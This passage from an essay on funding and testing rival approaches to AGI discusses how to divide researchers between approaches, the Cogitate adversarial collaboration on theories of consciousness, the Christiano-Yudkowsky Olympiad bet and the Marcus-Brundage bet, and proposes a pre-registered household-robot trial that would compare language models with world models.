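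of that limit. Twenty researchers achieve only about 10% of what is possible, while 80 achieve about 90%. With the same limits of 70% and 30%, putting all 100 researchers on A gives a 70% chance of success, and moving 20 of them to B lowers it to 64%. No other division does better than putting everyone on A.

A good argument against giving a little money to every approach is that an underfunded project may not show whether its approach works. The LeWAM world model was so small that its failures cannot show what a system thousands of times larger would do. If OpenCog's parts work only in combination, half the necessary budget might buy no useful information. Concentrating money on fewer approaches also lets a field move faster, which matters if people urgently need the result.

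The argument becomes weaker as a field grows. With 200 researchers, putting 100 on each approach gives a 79% chance of success, compared with 70% if all of them work on A, but self-interest may no longer produce the better division. In a field of 400 where everyone works on A, each person has a 0.175% chance of the prize, and a single person who switched to B would have only a 0.009% chance. If 30 people switched together, each would have a 0.22% chance. Kitcher therefore thought powerful laboratory directors could be useful, because they can take their whole group with them.

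New companies can do the same. AMI Labs had about a dozen researchers at launch and planned to have 50 within six months, according to IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026). Its first funding round comes to about $20 million for each of those 50. LeBrun told investors to expect years of fundamental research and no quick product, so the company may have time to get past the slow part of the curve. No cognitive architecture has recently received comparable support.

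It is unclear where language models are on their own curve. Their supporters can point out that more computation still makes them better, so taking any away would make them worse. But the scaling law suggests that the effect would be small. If the exponent b is 0.1, as in the earlier invented example, training a model with 5% less computation would widen the gap between its loss and the lowest possible loss by only about 0.5%. And 5% of every $200 billion is $10 billion, more than the new companies have raised in total. A company in a close race might still refuse to give up 5%, since it would bear the whole cost of exploring a rival approach while its competitors shared the benefit.

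## Agreeing on tests before the results are known

A funder who backs several approaches will eventually have results to compare, and by then each camp has a reason to read them in its own favour. Both camps claimed o3's score on the ARC puzzles as support, and neither had written down beforehand what score, reached by what method, would count against it. Rivals who agree on a test in advance lose most of the freedom to interpret results this way, because they have to say what they will measure and what each outcome would mean before anyone knows whom it will help.

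Two people who disagree also have to look for a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one of them. Many of the points people argue about most are not cruxes. LeCun's formula for compounding errors, for example, was not a crux for him, since he admitted its weakness without changing his mind. To check whether a question is a crux, each person can suppose that the answer has gone against them and say what they would then believe. If neither would believe anything different, an experiment that answers the question will not settle their dispute.

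### Two theories of consciousness

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together. One of the largest concerned consciousness, for which a 2021 survey counted 29 theories, according to The New York Times (2025). In 2018 the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni and others, who became the Cogitate Consortium, began planning a test of two of them. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that a network is conscious to the extent that its parts influence one another as a single whole. Its supporters expect to find that network mainly at the back of the brain. Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the brain plays an essential role.

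Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to agree on the design, three pairs of predictions and the criteria for failure. In February 2023, four months before the consortium first presented its results, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), the full report, came out in *Nature* two years later. In the study, 256 volunteers watched a series of faces, objects, letters and invented letters, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Brain scanners measured blood flow in 120 of the volunteers and magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.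 Only neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what a person sees? | Mainly at the back. This was right. | At the front too. This was right for the kind of image, but mostly wrong for the direction it faced. |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image. This was right for the kind of image, but not for its direction. | The front responds when the image appears and again when it disappears. Only the first response occurred. |
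| Which areas act in step? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts. This was wrong. | The front and the back, briefly. This was wrong by the agreed measure and partly right by another. |

The lack of a response when the image disappeared is hard to explain away. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern, although 123 of them responded when the image appeared. The same analysis found the pattern elsewhere in the brain, so the method could detect it. The failure of integrated information theory is easier to excuse, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where its supporters expected synchronized activity, compared with 472 at the front. Its supporters suggested that the coverage was too sparse and that they might have specified the wrong frequency.

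The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper, doubted that the project tested the theories meaningfully, and 124 experts signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Some of them developed the argument in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025), which maintains that the theory's core claims can't be tested even in principle. Joel Snyder, one of the critics, told The New York Times that other theories could have produced the same predictions.

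The consortium had conceded much of this in advance. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core and a separate claim about which brain areas carry it out. Ferrante and colleagues say that the core is difficult to test directly, so they tested the claims about brain areas. Supporters can change those claims while keeping the core, so the critics are right that the experiment could not refute either theory. But it did create a public record of which predictions failed, and nobody can now deny that the workspace theory predicted a response when the image disappeared.

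Few scientists in such projects admit defeat. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 people who had taken part in 13 of them. About a third said someone's beliefs had shifted, a quarter said nobody's had, and the rest said it was complicated. No one reported that the results favoured the other side. Still, 27 of the 29 would do it again, although all 29 came from finished or nearly finished projects, and people from failed projects may have liked the experience less. Respondents recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust and a written agreement that serves "almost as a contract".

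Later projects have tried to repair some of the weaknesses. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes another project, in which each side registers its predictions and the researchers will then compare the theories by an agreed Bayesian method. Unlike Cogitate, this project chose its formula for combining the evidence in advance.

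### The Olympiad forecasts

Two people can also commit themselves in advance without running an experiment, by putting probabilities on the same event. In November 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. They looked for a forecast on which they differed and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

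The wording was loose at first. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano explained on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he meant a system built before that summer's contest. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

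Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought an AI gold unlikely. The likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2, so an observer who began by trusting the two men equally should give Yudkowsky's view a probability of 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the observer should have given Yudkowsky's view 48%. Christiano had worked this out beforehand. He promised Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, meaning a factor of two, if an AI won gold, and an eighth of a bit to himself if none did.

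Even a factor of two may be too large. Christiano wrote that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was weak evidence about whether progress in general is smooth or sudden, since few people had been working on theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The two men also expected similar methods to succeed, so the gold medals could not show whose idea of intelligence was better.

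Bets on events that both sides think unlikely are a slow way to learn. If 16% was exactly the right probability, Yudkowsky would gain a factor of two about one time in six and lose a little the rest of the time. He would need about 200 independent bets of this kind, on average, to build up a ratio of 1,000. If one side said 80% and the other 20%, and 80% was right, about eight bets would be enough.

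Unlike most forecasters, Christiano stated in advance how a loss would change his other beliefs. He said a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. This made the event something of a crux for him, though it could not settle the argument.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

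- following the plot of a new film
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing obituaries as good as those in The New York Times, without inventions
- learning almost any new video game within hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert
- writing books that could win a Pulitzer Prize
- writing screenplays that could win an Oscar
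- making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Judges acceptable to both will decide, and each task is allowed about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work. At these stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Forecasters on Metaculus gave him 17% in January 2025. Marcus's estimate of Brundage's chances cannot be inferred from the stakes, because anyone who put them below 91% would have had reason to take Marcus's side.

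Neither man had won by December 2026. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts at the end of 2025, judged that AI could perhaps manage the reading task, but not any four of the ten. In early September 2026, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Marcus is a party to the bet, and he made that count before GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's mathematical results. Brundage now has a reasonable case on video games and formal proofs, and a weaker one on scientific discovery. But he can miss only two tasks. If models fail the book and screenplay tasks, he needs all of the other eight. Even if he had an independent 90% chance on each, his chance of winning would be only 43%.

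The terms are much better than those of most public arguments about AI, but the result will be weak evidence about which approach is right. Marcus could lose the bet to a system of the kind he favours, since one that joined a language model to symbolic tools could pass all ten tasks. He could also win after AGI has arrived by most definitions, because one of the tasks is to write a prize-winning novel, which few people can do.

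### A procedure for rival approaches

The three cases between them contain most of what a test of AGI approaches would need. Before any work starts, each side should put six things in writing:

1. Its core claim, in words that the other side agrees are the point in dispute.
2. A result that it expects and its rival does not, and how a neutral party will measure it.
3. A date by which the result should appear.
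4. A probability for every possible outcome, including the failure of both sides.
5. A budget large enough that it would accept a failure as its own.
6. What it will concede if it turns out to be wrong.

Under the fourth item, each side should also say how probable its predicted result would be if its core claim were false. If a side answers 45% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, the test will provide little evidence about the claim. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes how easily researchers can end up with such a test. When they look for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction, they may settle on a peripheral question, and some of the predictions will depend on extra assumptions that nobody holds with much confidence.

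### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The procedure would suit the dispute over whether language models or learned world models will first let robots work in unfamiliar homes. Both approaches have a long way to go. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus in 2026 that no humanoid robot in use is "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human". V-JEPA 2 has planned simple movements in unfamiliar laboratories, which is much easier than working in a home kitchen.

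The language-model side might claim that a model trained on enough text, pictures and robot recordings can choose a robot's actions without a separate system for predicting physical results. The world-model side might claim that a robot will keep failing among unfamiliar objects unless it predicts what each action will do. Since many robots now combine the two approaches, the sides would have to agree on what each may use. The world-model team could use a language model to interpret the request, but its system would have to choose actions by comparing predicted results. The language-model team could use any controller that has no trained predictor of future states. A third team could enter a hybrid, whose result would be useful but would not count for either side.

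The sides could borrow the first job from Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, which requires a robot to wash dishes, unload the dishwasher and stack everything in a cabinet without breaking anything, in less than 120% of the time a person needs. Two more jobs could be fetching a named object and making a simple meal, although Marcus and Brundage left cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen out of their bet because it depends on hardware. Both teams would use the same model of robot and freeze their systems before an arbiter chose 40 homes. Judges would watch video edited to hide which team's system controlled the robot.

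Each team gets $50 million and the same robot recordings. A system passes if it succeeds in at least 70% of its 120 trials by the end of 2029. Chance could move the score by about eight percentage points either way, and by more if some homes are much harder than others, so the agreement should provide for another 40 homes if the first score is close to 70%. The table gives invented forecasts for the two sides. Its last column shows the probability that an observer who started at 50% should then assign to the world-model side being right.

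| Outcome | World-model side's forecast | Language-model side's forecast | Belief in the world-model side afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the world model passes | 45% | 10% | 82% |
| Only the language model passes | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| Both pass | 15% | 25% | 38% |
| Neither passes | 35% | 25% | 58% |

Only the first two outcomes would be informative. Each side forecasts a roughly even chance that the test will leave the question open, and a funder should know that before paying for it.

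The concessions have to match what the test can show. If only the language model passes, the world-model side would withdraw its claim about household robots, but it could still believe that AGI needs a world model. If only the world model passes, the language-model side would accept that robots benefit from a trained predictor. The funder could also promise a fifth of its next robotics budget to whichever team passes if the other fails.

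### Objections to prior agreement

Opponents often expect the same near future. Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a sharper disagreement than the Olympiad and could not find one that events would settle in time. The two robotics camps would probably both predict better robots next year, but they might disagree about how results will vary with the task. The world-model side should expect its lead to grow as jobs get longer or as more things in the room move, while the language-model side has no reason to expect that. If two camps agree about everything measurable in the next few years, their dispute is about what happens later, and a funder has no reason to drop either in the meantime.

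A deadline also favours whichever approach matures fastest. Neural networks would have lost almost any contest held in 1975. Equal budgets from now on would not make the robot test fair either, because the language-model team starts with a model that was already very expensive to train. One remedy is to run the trial at several budgets. Suppose that with $10 million, $20 million and $40 million, the language-model robot succeeds in 50%, 55% and 58% of trials, and the world-model robot in 15%, 30% and 45%. The language model is ahead at every budget, but the world model gains 15 points from each doubling, and a sensible funder would want to see the result at $80 million. The gains might stop there, but the trial would still have shown which approach is improving faster as well as which leads now, whereas a single deadline shows only which leads.

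Such projects take years, cost a great deal and compare only a few theories at a time, as *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out. Seven approaches to AGI make 21 pairs, and Cogitate spent seven years on one pair of theories. The full procedure is therefore worthwhile mainly when a large spending decision depends on the answer. In smaller disputes, making a dated forecast with a probability takes almost no time or money.

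Finally, the losers can adjust their assumptions and carry on, as supporters of both theories of consciousness have done. Lakatos would have allowed this, and sometimes it is the right response. An agreement can limit it by listing the acceptable excuses beforehand. The world-model team might say in advance that a failure caused by a broken gripper does not count against its approach but one caused by a bad plan does. If it later blames something not on the list, such as the training data, it can register a new prediction for the improved version, but the earlier failure stays on its record.

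Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who welcomed the Cogitate study, thinks the most we can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". In AI, those people include students still choosing a laboratory and investors still choosing a company. They have less to lose by changing their minds than LeCun or Amodei, and over ten years their choices will have more influence on which approaches get a serious trial.
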